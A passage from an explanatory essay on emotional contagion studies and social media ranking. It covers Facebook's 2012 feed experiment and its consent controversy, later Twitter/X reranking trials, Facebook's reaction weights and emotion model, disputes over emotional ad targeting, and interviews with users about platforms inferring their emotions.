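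Kramer and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that people just copy their friends' vocabulary, but argued that copying can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. This is a reasonable argument, but tact would also explain that result. The argument also relies on the two smaller changes in the table, and the paper's statistics for both appear to contain errors. For the rise in negative words, the paper reports a d of 0.001, but the test statistic implies about 0.01. For the rise in positive words, it reports a p-value below 0.003, but the test statistic implies about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence.

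The crude word count may also have hidden part of a real effect. It scores "not happy" as positive, so the system must have withheld some of the wrong posts and misclassified some of the replies, and such errors usually make differences between groups look smaller. The change to the feed was also mild, since a missing post could reappear an hour later, and a week of ordinary life affects people's moods far more than a few missing status updates.

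Facebook users who saw less of other people's good news wrote slightly less cheerfully, which surprised people who thought such news makes users miserable by comparison. The result doesn't rule out envy, because a person can envy a friend's holiday and still post something cheerful, and LIWC would count only the cheerful words.

Facebook had already studied contagion without altering anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues (2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of status messages where it fell, and also of messages by those users' friends in dry cities. They described the result as contagion of "emotional expression", which is a more accurate name for what both studies measured. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) also avoided manipulation, citing its unknown consequences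 for the people involved. They observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and used a statistical model to allow for other explanations. Randomly changing feeds is a cleaner test of cause and effect, but researchers who do it have to address consent.

### The dispute over consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote in their paper that they read none of the text because software did all the word counting. They also wrote that every user had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, which they treated as informed consent to the research. Matthew Salganik disagrees in his textbook *Bit by Bit*, which states that the participants did not consent and that no third party oversaw the ethics of the study.

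American universities have review boards that check research on people before it starts. Cornell's board decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. This is hard to accept completely because the paper lists all three researchers, including the two from Cornell, as designers of the experiment, although Kramer ran it and analysed the data.

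In July 2014, Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern*. The journal's policy follows the Common Rule, the US government's standard for research on people, which treats informed consent and a chance to opt out as best practice in most cases. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rule, and the rule did not prevent the researchers from using its data. Verma therefore defended the decision to publish, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's data collection may not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out. The journal did not retract the paper.

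Kramer apologised publicly and suggested that the results had not been worth the anxiety they caused. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which argued that small effects matter on a network of Facebook's size because they could add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, and which noted the link between emotions and physical health. An effect large enough to matter for public health was large enough to justify asking people first, while a trivial effect would have made both consent and the finding less important.

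The public was angry about more than review boards. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, studied readers' comments on news stories about the experiment. Roemmich and Andalibi (2021), in *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, report that commenters objected that Facebook had manipulated people, experimented on them without consent and used their data in ways they did not expect, and that many distrusted the company anyway. People often comment on news stories because they are annoyed, so the comments show what kinds of objection people had but not how common each one was.

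Defenders of the experiment point out that platforms test their feeds all the time. The paper makes a similar argument, describing the experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually uses to develop its ranking, in this case to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging. Facebook has to rank posts somehow, and it had never asked users' permission for its ordinary ranking to hide a friend's good news either.

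The argument explains why people at Facebook may have seen nothing unusual in the study, but it does less to answer the objections, because someone who dislikes being manipulated is unlikely to be reassured that it happens every day. danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Untangling research and practice* that academics who concentrated on review boards and consent forms had missed the reason people were upset, a growing discomfort with "big data" in general. boyd wanted a single approach to ethics for corporate practice and research. Otherwise, a company could run the same test, not publish it, and avoid much of the criticism.

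The 2012 system classified posts but did not use an estimate of a participant's mood to decide which ones to withhold, so it applied the same rule to a grieving user and a newly engaged one with the same settings.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Later researchers studied feeds without a platform's help and asked people how they felt. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. The researchers recruited 806 American users who agreed to install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, and covered the screen meanwhile so that nobody saw them early. The researchers separately obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

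Participants then read the tweets from both sets in a single random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

People whose tweets the ranking selected seemed angrier than those whose tweets were in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, or nearly half the typical spread in the ratings. Readers also felt angrier, but by only 0.27. The writers seemed sadder by 0.22, and readers felt sadder by 0.09. For political tweets, the increases in anger were larger, at 0.75 for writers and 0.37 for readers.

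Readers also felt 0.12 standard deviations happier with the tweets selected by the ranking. Milli and colleagues had predicted this, but they had expected anger, sadness and anxiety to fall. They reasoned that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back, and that people would come back if they felt good. Instead, all four emotions increased. An engagement ranking that promotes whatever provokes a reaction would produce this pattern.

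In this audit, the tone of the selected tweets changed much more than readers' feelings did. That is a reason not to use a post's tone to estimate v, its effect on the reader, in a mood-responsive ranking. Even the measured change in readers' feelings may be too high, because people who have just rated an author as furious may be more likely to call themselves angry.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and took the top ten. Compared with the engagement ranking, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both expressed in the tweets and felt by the user. The approach is attractive because it doesn't require estimating anyone's mood. However, the same person rated each tweet for feeling and preference in one sitting, so the disliked tweets would tend to be the upsetting ones. Hostility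 also fell, mainly because the selection removed posts from the user's political opponents, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

The researchers used readers' ratings to measure the emotions of each tweet's author and checked them against labels from GPT-4, a language model, which gave similar results. Readers reported their own emotions, and no software inferred them. Participants judged the tweets one at a time in a survey, without scrolling past the dull ones as they would on Twitter, so the audit is better evidence of which tweets the ranking algorithm selected than of how people feel when using Twitter.

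### Moving hostile posts on X

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's X feeds as they used the site. Science published the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political content. Participants agreed to install an extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order, which added a delay of about three seconds when the feed first opened.

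A language model checked each political post in participants' X feeds for eight features, such as support for political violence, hostility to the other party and opposition to cooperation with it. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group spent a week with hostile posts moved far down the feed. Another group saw additional hostile posts, which the researchers took from other participants' feeds because they didn't have access to all posts on X. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

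Participants occasionally saw a yellow box resembling a post in their feed, where they rated how much they felt one negative emotion (anger or sadness) and one positive emotion (calm or excitement) on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. Pushing hostile posts down lowered anger by 5.05 points and sadness by 3.68, while adding hostile posts raised anger by 5.13 points and sadness by 4.38. Neither change affected calm or excitement.

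On that slider, 0 meant "none at all" and 25 meant "a little", so the effect on anger was about a fifth of the distance between them. Moving hostile posts down the feed cut exposure to them by 91%, which suggests that a platform would struggle to produce a much bigger effect with the same method. Adding hostile posts raised exposure by only 23%, yet changed anger by about as much. One likely reason is the position of the survey box. In the first experiment, the control group saw it soon after a hostile post, and the treatment group saw it where such a post would have been. The answers therefore reflect how people felt just after reading a hostile post, or just after the point where one had been removed.

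The researchers could not detect that reaction the day after the experiment, when participants rated how often they had felt 15 emotions while using social media that week. No change was statistically significant. This question was less sensitive than the one in the feed, since people had to remember a whole week and choose from a few broad answers, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. Feelings about the opposing party did still differ the next day, by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

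Unlike in 2012, participants knew they were in a study. They had installed the software themselves and received $20 for completing the study, but Piccardi and colleagues told them only the essentials about its purpose so that their expectations would not influence their answers. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so users can evidently agree to an experiment on their feeds without being able to tell what it is doing. The language model checked posts for hostility and did not estimate how participants felt.

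### Trials that lasted weeks or months

Two larger studies published in 2026 looked for effects over longer periods. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In the main sample of 4,965 people, changing the feed had no significant effect on subjective well-being in either direction. This was not simply because participants ignored the new feed. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of engagement, and several of their political opinions moved in a conservative direction.

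The researchers used X's own ranking and did not add an emotional target to it. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's published code from the same year predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or staying on a tweet for two minutes. Neither study measured whether those predictions also reflected users' moods.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 American participants over six months around the 2024 election. Some moved posts expressing compassion or curiosity up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and moral outrage down. Others added news from reliable outlets, or political posts likely to surprise or please people on both sides. Again, the software classified posts, and the researchers used surveys to gather information about people.

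Taken together, the five rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, but participants' accounts of their recent experiences on social media became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Two rankings were mainly responsible, the one that added news (0.068) and the one that added posts challenging political stereotypes (0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they mention earlier findings that negative news causes negative emotions, and say the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The added news also reduced hostility between the parties a little, even though it made people's experiences worse. The ranking that demoted insults and outrage reduced hostility a little too, with no significant decline in people's experiences.

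The lack of an effect on well-being is less conclusive than the sample size suggests. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, where their feeds stayed the same. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Well-being is also a broad judgement about life, and health, money and family affect it far more than the order of posts does, so I would be more surprised by a large effect than by none.

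These studies measured how reordering feeds affected people's use of the platforms. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. These results suggest that a gentler feed need not drive users away, though even a fraction of a minute matters to a company that shows advertising to hundreds of millions of people.

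### The experiment nobody has published

There is fairly good evidence that what people have just read modestly changes how angry or sad they say they are. The Piccardi experiment showed this with random assignment on a live site. There is no comparable evidence that reordering feeds makes people happier or sadder over weeks.

None of these studies could show whether a feed that responds to one person's mood would have a stronger effect. The researchers who redesigned rankings scored posts without considering the reader's current state, then averaged the results over hundreds or thousands of people. An average near zero could mean that nobody was affected, or that opposite effects cancelled out, as when a post about bereavement comforts a widower and upsets somebody else. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*,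 labelled the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 Americans, but also did not estimate the users' moods.

A proper test of mood-based feeds would need at least three groups. The first would keep the ordinary feed, the second would get a feed based on an estimate of each person's own mood, and the third would get a feed from the same system but based on the estimate for a randomly chosen stranger. Everyone would report how they felt before and after reading. If people did equally well with a stranger's estimate, any benefit would come from gentler posts in general, and the platform would have no reason to infer anyone's mood.

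Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that using the right person's mood changes anger by one point, a fifth of the change Piccardi and colleagues achieved by removing nearly all hostile posts. Measuring an effect a fifth as large equally well takes 25 times as many people, so their experiment would need about 18,000 participants instead of 727. That is nearly twice the final sample in Stray and colleagues' experiment, but a small number for a platform.

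It would also be harder to run honestly. People who know that a feed is estimating their mood may post differently or start watching their own feelings, which would distort the result. Hiding the purpose from them would avoid this but raise the same objection that people made to Facebook in 2014.

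## How Facebook has used emotional signals in ranking and advertising

Documents confirm that Facebook has ranked posts in its feed using the reaction buttons people pressed and, by 2022, software's guesses about how a post would make people feel. Much of the evidence on ranking comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. A former executive says Facebook also helped advertisers reach people in a low mood, but the company says it offered no such tool.

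### What an angry face was worth

In 2016 Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" buttons alongside "like". People who press one know they are showing a feeling to their friends, but few probably know how much it counts in ranking posts.

In 2017 users were commenting, liking and resharing less, so Facebook created a measure called "meaningful social interactions" and built it into its feed ranking in early 2018. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the point values from an internal note. A like was worth 1 point, any other reaction 5, and a comment with at least roughly five different words 30. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

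The team had little more than a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also looked at experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more the people who wrote them would then post. The five points for an angry face therefore reflected what people said they valued and what kept them posting, rather than measuring anger. A furious comment earned the same 30 points as a kind one of the same length. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

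This example of the possible effect uses the 2018 weights and invented probabilities, and leaves out the multipliers for closeness. A story about a hospice closing has a 12% chance of an angry reaction from the widower and a 2% chance of a long comment, so it scores 0.12 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.2. A friend's photograph has a 40% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment, so it scores 0.7. If Facebook cuts the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the story falls to 0.6 and the photograph ranks first. But if the chance of a long comment on the story is 3%, the story scores 0.9 and still ranks first, because angry comments still earn points.

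Facebook's data scientists soon warned in memos that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm change. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own campaigns, so an internal analysis from 2019 is better evidence. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, as Nieman Lab (2021) recounts from Washington Post reporting.

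Facebook's two representatives replied in general terms and did not dispute the weights. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a dedicated team works to limit the damage. A spokesman said that some of America's political divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline made it sound as if Facebook had given extra weight only to anger, when all five new reactions got the same extra weight. The objection is correct and matters for judging Facebook's intent. The equal weighting also means that for almost two years, an angry reaction counted as much towards a post's ranking as a "love" reaction.

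According to Metz, all the reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. By September 2020 Facebook had cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and it planned to reduce it to zero around 1 October. A July 2020 proposal shows that staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". When the weight went to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same, according to Nieman Lab.

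Facebook's ranking system predicted whether someone would press a button, which did not require knowing how that person felt. Gizmodo's index of the released documents includes one titled "Using p(anger) to Reduce the Impact Angry Reactions Have on Ranking Levers", where p(anger) most likely means the predicted chance of an angry click. A click is a rough guide to feeling. Metz quotes an internal note from 2019 explaining that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

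### Predicting how a post will make people feel

Engineers at Meta tried to get past this ambiguity with a model that predicts how viewers will respond emotionally to a post, described in *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System* (Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They decided against detecting the feelings of the person posting, partly because they considered it "ethically questionable" and partly because an excited post can make its readers angry. They were trying to estimate something like v, the post's effect on the reader, in the earlier formula for a mood-responsive feed, and had no equivalent of p, the chance that the user is sad tonight.

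Their list of 15 responses includes some that most psychologists would not call emotions, such as feeling informed. It also separates constructive anger, a response to something infuriating but worth knowing, from destructive anger, a response to content that is merely unpleasant or close to breaking the rules.

To train the model, the engineers used 90 days of reactions, shares, hides and reports, and a program that picked out comments such as "This is so cute". They also had 348 annotators label nearly 820,000 posts with how "someone" might feel after seeing them, so the labels described an imagined typical reader. To make the labels personal, the engineers assumed that anyone who had liked a post labelled "inspired" had felt inspired. This assumption is generous, since people often like posts to be friendly. It would have been wrong for negative feelings, because people often like a sad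 post out of sympathy, so the engineers dropped the labels for anger, sadness and fear. The model still learned to predict clicks on the sad and angry buttons.

The finished model summarises each post's likely emotional effect, and the reactions it may draw, in a list of 32 numbers. The engineers fed these numbers into one of Facebook's existing ranking models, which predicts how a user would answer a survey question about their preferences for that post. The numbers came only from the half of the emotion model that processes the post. Adding the other half, which represents the user through information such as interests and profile text, made little difference. The emotional information about a post was therefore the same for every reader, and the widower's grief could affect his ranking only through any data the ranking model already had on his habits.

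Facebook tested this for 14 days on more than 20 million users, roughly thirty times as many as in the 2012 experiment. The visibility of content such as misinformation and engagement bait fell by more than 0.6%, and likes rose by about 0.4%. Facebook then launched the change to a larger group of users, and the trends generally held. These effects are modest, but the 32 numbers became the most important input to that ranking model.

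This trial is the clearest public evidence that a large platform has used emotional inference to rank a feed, but it is weaker evidence that the inferences were correct. The engineers did not ask users how posts made them feel, because they thought such questions intrusive and potentially unreliable, but they did compare the annotators' labels with users' reactions. Posts that annotators called entertaining tended to get "haha" reactions (a correlation of 0.41), while the correlation between anger labels and angry reactions was only 0.14 to 0.25. The trial showed that guesses about emotional response help predict what people say they want to see, which is useful to Facebook whether or not the guesses are right about any particular reader.

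### The 2017 document about young Australians

The argument over advertising started on 1 May 2017, when The Australian, a national newspaper, reported on an internal Facebook document from that year. The document was 23 pages long and written for a major Australian bank, according to VICE's *Facebook Has to Keep Apologizing for Its Business Model*.

The document described an analysis of 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work. The Conversation's *Protecting young people’s privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties* lists feelings that Facebook claimed it could distinguish, including "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" and "a failure". The analysis found that young people tended to express anticipation early in the week and reflection at the weekend. It also covered posts about losing weight and feeling confident about one's body.

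Facebook accepted that the document was real, as Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reported, but called the newspaper's premise misleading. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook stated that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. The company admitted that the work had bypassed its research review process.

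The document and the denial can both be accurate, because the document was about which feelings Facebook could identify and the denial was about what advertisers could select when buying an advertisement. An advertiser could still use such findings without selecting people by emotion. If it knows that young people look back on their week on Sunday evening, it can show every 17-year-old the same advertisement at that time without knowing how any of them feels. Facebook had shared the findings with an advertiser, and outsiders cannot easily check its statement that the analysis was never used for targeting.

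Anonymous totals still depend on emotion recognition, since software must normally assign feelings to posts before anyone can count them. The document was meant to impress a client, so it may exaggerate how well the software did this. The studies of text described earlier also give good reason to doubt that software in 2017 could reliably distinguish a teenager who felt useless from one who felt defeated. Advertisers could act on these labels even when they were wrong.

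### Wynn-Williams's account and Meta's reply

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, when she was director of global public policy. She described deliberate emotional targeting in her memoir *Careless People* and before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* (Bellens, 2025) summarises her testimony as a claim that Meta aimed advertisements at teenagers according to how they felt.

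Her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), describe how "emotional targeting" works. She says Meta collects what people post or delete, their photographs, comments and private conversations, and their activity elsewhere on the internet. It adds financial, health and browsing data from brokers, works out each person's emotional state, and sells advertisers access to people whose vulnerabilities or desires suit the product. She wrote that the practice was widespread throughout her time there and that Meta "systematically" identified teenagers in a fragile state. She could not recall senior executives showing concern for those teenagers, but said they worried that the public would find out.

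Meta dismissed the memoir as a "mix of out-of-date and previously reported claims" and false accusations about its executives, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. It also obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting the book, under a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving the company. The order enforces a contract and doesn't settle whether what she wrote is true. Meta's remark about the book doesn't specifically address the claim about teenagers. The 2017 statement remains the more specific denial of that claim.

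Wynn-Williams spoke under oath and had worked closely with the company's leaders, so her account deserves some weight, but she worked on policy and did not build the advertising system. To support her description, she cites in her written answers 2016 marketing research on how brands can "tap into emotions" and a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability. Advertisers were appealing to emotions long before Facebook, and emotional stability is a lasting trait. Neither source shows that a teenager saw an advertisement because software had classified that teenager as miserable.

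The disagreement is partly about definitions. Her definition includes a diet advertisement that reaches a girl because she follows fitness accounts and has been visiting weight-loss sites. The girl may well be unhappy about her body, and the advertiser may be counting on that, but no one has estimated her mood. Facebook denied only that it offered an option to select people by emotional state. An advertising system that only predicts clicks could also learn to show such advertisements to people when they feel low, just as the engagement ranker did with sad stories.

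Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that material Wynn-Williams had supplied showed Facebook's advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. If he described it correctly, Facebook's 2017 statement left out something important, although the company could have developed such tools without ever offering them to advertisers. Records of which options advertisers could select, and which data determined who saw their advertisements, would be far better evidence than either side's description.

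### What the companies' researchers publish

Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also publish research on emotion. *Knowing Your Users by Heart* (Alloing, Fortant and colleagues, 2025) systematically and critically reviews papers by the two companies' research teams, examining how the papers define emotions, what the research is for and how it identifies feelings.

Alloing and colleagues found that the papers rely on simplified definitions that suit automatic detection. Most of the research aims to improve users' well-being, but does so by using whatever affects them. The methods mainly produce data with emotional labels, which the platforms can use to train their algorithms. Alloing and colleagues conclude that the two companies turn emotions into a commodity and shape users' behaviour. They also interpret the papers partly as stories told to scientists and investors to justify new products.

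UQAM's *Corpus de publications scientifiques*, a catalogue from the Université du Québec à Montréal, lists each Meta paper's method, amount of data, definition of emotion and any mention of ethics. One entry covers a study of how much people reveal about themselves, based on the posts of 412,470 Facebook users. The only entry under "definition of emotions" is LIWC, the word-counting program from the 2012 experiment, which supports the complaint about simplified definitions. Other entries concern facial reactions in video, hate speech, and devices for sending a touch to someone far away.

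The collection therefore covers more than emotion recognition on social media, and its coding is not always reliable. The paper by Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues is coded as not explicitly mentioning ethics, yet their objection to detecting an author's feelings was an ethical one. A larger problem is that publications show only what a company's researchers studied and were allowed to release. Few papers report whether the company later used the work. The paper by Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues does, so it is more informative about Facebook's feed than a long list of prototypes would be. As for the review's claim about motives, companies certainly benefit from appearing to care about well-being, but some of their researchers may also mean it.

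### What the platforms disclose in 2026

Meta now publishes descriptions of its ranking systems and last updated these descriptions in June 2026. *Facebook Feed AI system* covers posts from friends and followed accounts. The predictions it lists all concern behaviour, such as whether someone will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, follow a link or look up who reacted to it. For posts from strangers, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* adds viewing time, likes, shares, screenshots and joining a group. Neither description lists an estimate of the user's mood.

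That is useful evidence but not proof, because Meta calls these "some of the significant predictions" and does not claim to list them all. Some listed inputs, such as a numerical profile of the viewer and the current time, could also carry unlabelled emotional information, as in the widower's ordinary feed. The descriptions don't name the 2022 emotional model, though its 32 numbers could easily count as "features of the post". Meta does infer distress when it screens posts for suicide risk, but it uses a separate system for that.

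Most other recommenders also rely mainly on predicted engagement, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*. TikTok said in 2020 that its recommendations use interactions such as likes and finished videos, details of the video, and device and account settings. YouTube reported in 2021 that it also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give. A predicted rating is closer to a feeling than a predicted click is, but it measures satisfaction with a video and doesn't show the viewer's mood before watching.

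Facebook's users have some control over their feeds. They can hide a post, pause posts from an account, mark favourites, or open a tab that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. "Show more" and "show less" raise or lower the score of a post and others like it. If the widower has had enough of bereavement posts, he can press "show less", and Facebook doesn't have to infer that he is grieving. But he has to do this post by post, possibly at a bad moment, and the effect is temporary. None of these controls would let him see or correct an estimate of his mood, if Facebook had one.

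Researchers have been working with Meta employees to make Facebook's feed more responsive to what users ask for. On the website of the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit organisation, they explain that they are changing the ranking for users who choose to take part, so that it responds to their feedback. This approach relies on people saying what they want, and participants know that their feed is changing.

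Trials over harm to young users have put social media companies' designs before juries. In *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, Lanier (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that a jury had found for her client in KGM v. Meta and Google, the first social media addiction case decided by an American jury. Her account is partisan because she represented the winner, but the verdict is a matter of record. A company can lose an addiction case solely because of features that keep people using its product, so the verdict does not establish that Meta or Google estimated anyone's emotions.

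People's conversations with Meta's AI assistant now give the company more revealing data than any reaction button. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use these conversations to personalise the posts and advertisements people see, except in a few regions such as the European Union and the UK. In its harmless example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta promised not to use conversations about certain subjects for advertising, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

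The announcement was about interests. Meta did not say that it would estimate moods, but it did not list them among the excluded subjects either. People tell chatbots how they feel in plain words, which is the kind of text that software analyses best. If the widower tells the assistant that he hasn't been able to sleep since his wife died, Meta might class the conversation as health and keep it away from advertisers, or it might class it as an interest in mattresses and use it to choose his ads.

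## What interviewed users said about having their emotions inferred

In the summer of 2019, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed 13 social media users about how they would feel if a platform inferred their emotions. *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (Andalibi and Buss, 2020) reports that most disliked the idea. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this view is, but long interviews can show the reasons behind it. Better software would not address several of the reasons these users gave.

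### Thirteen people and an imagined platform

Andalibi and Buss advertised a screening survey through their own social media accounts and on Craigslist, a classified advertising site, in Detroit and Houston, which they chose for their diversity. They invited 20 of the 100 people who answered, and 13 took part for $30 each. They looked for people who had posted about both a good and a bad experience from the past year, so that each interview could start from real events. The good experiences included new jobs and buying a house, and the bad ones included lost jobs, break-ups and illness.

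The participants were between 20 and 58 years old. Nine were women, one was a man and three described their gender in other ways. Eight were white, two Black, two Asian and one Indian, and eleven had at least a college degree. Three participants knew one of the researchers, so the other researcher interviewed them. The published quotations identify people only by number, from P1 to P13.

The interviews took place by phone or video and lasted 106 minutes on average. Participants first discussed how they used social media, what they thought happened to their posts and what emotions meant to them. The interviewer then asked them to recall an experience of their own and imagine that the platform they used most had worked out how they felt. In one version of this scenario, they had described their feelings openly. In another, they had only hinted at them, and in the last, they had posted nothing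 about the experience but might have shopped or read about it. The widower's birthday post, with its cheerful caption, falls somewhere between the last two versions.

The scenarios gave no purpose for the inference and did not describe a feed that responded to mood. Follow-up questions covered advertising, offers of support and predictions of future feelings. Much of what participants said about feeds therefore came from their own ideas of what a platform might do.

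One researcher labelled each relevant remark in five of the transcripts with a short code, such as "wanting to know why information is being collected". The two researchers then refined the codes and grouped them into themes. They did the same with five more interviews, and the last three produced no new themes. The researchers did not compare answers to the different versions of the scenario, because participants moved back and forth between them. The study therefore doesn't show whether people mind less when software reads a feeling they have stated openly.

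### One set of interviews, three papers

Roemmich and Andalibi's 2021 paper covers automated wellbeing support, and Grill and Andalibi's 2022 paper covers accuracy and transparency. Both also report 13 interviews of 77 to 120 minutes, which came from 100 survey responses and 20 invitations.

The 2020, 2021 and 2022 papers draw on the same interviews. The participant tables in the 2020 and 2022 papers match line by line, including the sites each person used. The 2021 paper gives totals. It lists the youngest participant as 22 instead of 20, but its average age of 32.4, its counts by gender and race, and its eleven Facebook users all agree with the tables. Identical quotations confirm that the interviews are the same. P7's remark about advertising expensive things to vulnerable people appears in the 2020 and 2022 papers, and P5's remark about "toxic interactions" on the internet appears in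 the 2021 and 2022 papers.

The three papers report the views of the same 13 people, so they do not independently confirm each other. Researchers often publish several papers from long interviews, and Grill and Andalibi say that theirs belongs to a larger project. But Roemmich and Andalibi present the 2020 paper as earlier work that their own study builds on, so readers could easily mistake the three papers for separate studies that agree. The overlap also lets readers follow the same person from paper to paper, which shows that some participants have more complicated views than any single quotation suggests.

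### How they thought about emotions

Participants saw emotions as different from other personal data. P5 called knowing how someone feels "the most intimate understanding of a person", and P3 compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. P4 found emotions too personal for professional settings.

They also thought that emotions drive behaviour. P6 said that emotions dictate both how people act and how healthy they are. P5 concluded that anyone who really knows how people feel can control them.

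Some users doubted that software could understand something as complicated as emotion. P1 said that feelings are hard to define even for the person having them, and that there are "a million things in between" happy, sad and angry. P3 said that everyone feels happiness and sadness differently, and considered this a great part of being alive.

Both beliefs could be true despite the apparent conflict, because a company may not need to understand people well to influence them. The engagement ranker described earlier used only a rough pattern in the widower's behaviour to move sad stories up his feed. A company can also act on a wrong reading.

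### Detecting a feeling and predicting one

Most participants found emotion detection invasive or frightening. P11, the only man, objected that no one had given permission. P12 compared it to having cameras inside the house, and it reminded P5 of *1984*. P2 was scared that algorithms can "so easily see into who we are".

P3 objected that a platform that reads emotions is trying to understand its users as another person would, but the users have no control over it. Andalibi and Buss explain that when a friend misreads someone's mood in conversation, that person can usually notice and correct the mistake, but users can't do the same with a platform if they don't know what it has concluded.

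Some participants objected more to predictions of their feelings than to other inferences. P4 would have accepted the inferences except for those about future feelings. P7 said that half the time she can't predict her own feelings, and asked what right anyone had to tell her what she would feel tomorrow or a year from now. The forecasting results described earlier give some support to her doubt that prediction works, but her objection to being told what she will feel would apply even if the predictions were perfect.

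A mood-responsive feed could not easily stay within the limit P4 set. Even if it detects only the widower's current mood, to choose a post that will help him, it has to predict how he will feel after reading it.

Four of the 13 participants were not entirely uncomfortable with detection or prediction. P9 was not disturbed because people make assumptions about each other all the time, although she wanted to know how the software reached its predictions. P12 wasn't bothered because she doesn't post anything "too crazy and radical". Other participants were just as careful about what they posted but were still uncomfortable.

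P12 also compared detection to cameras in the house. Her remarks are consistent if her main objection is to secrecy. She made the comparison while imagining that she had found out about the detection afterwards, and Grill and Andalibi quote her as saying she would be fine with it if the company asked permission and explained the purpose in advance. P9 thought that advertisements based on people's emotions were harmful. The four are better described as accepting detection on certain conditions than as supporting it.

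### Whether the purpose makes a difference

Andalibi and Buss divide participants into those who cared what a platform would do with the inference and those who objected whatever the purpose. P2, in the first group, wasn't particularly bothered by the inference itself, but she would mind a lot if somebody with direct power over her began treating her differently because of a prediction. P8 also said her worry would depend on the use. P3, by contrast, said, "Good or bad it's still an invasion of privacy." P5 thought detection was unnecessary and was inclined to dislike it even if the purpose was innocent.

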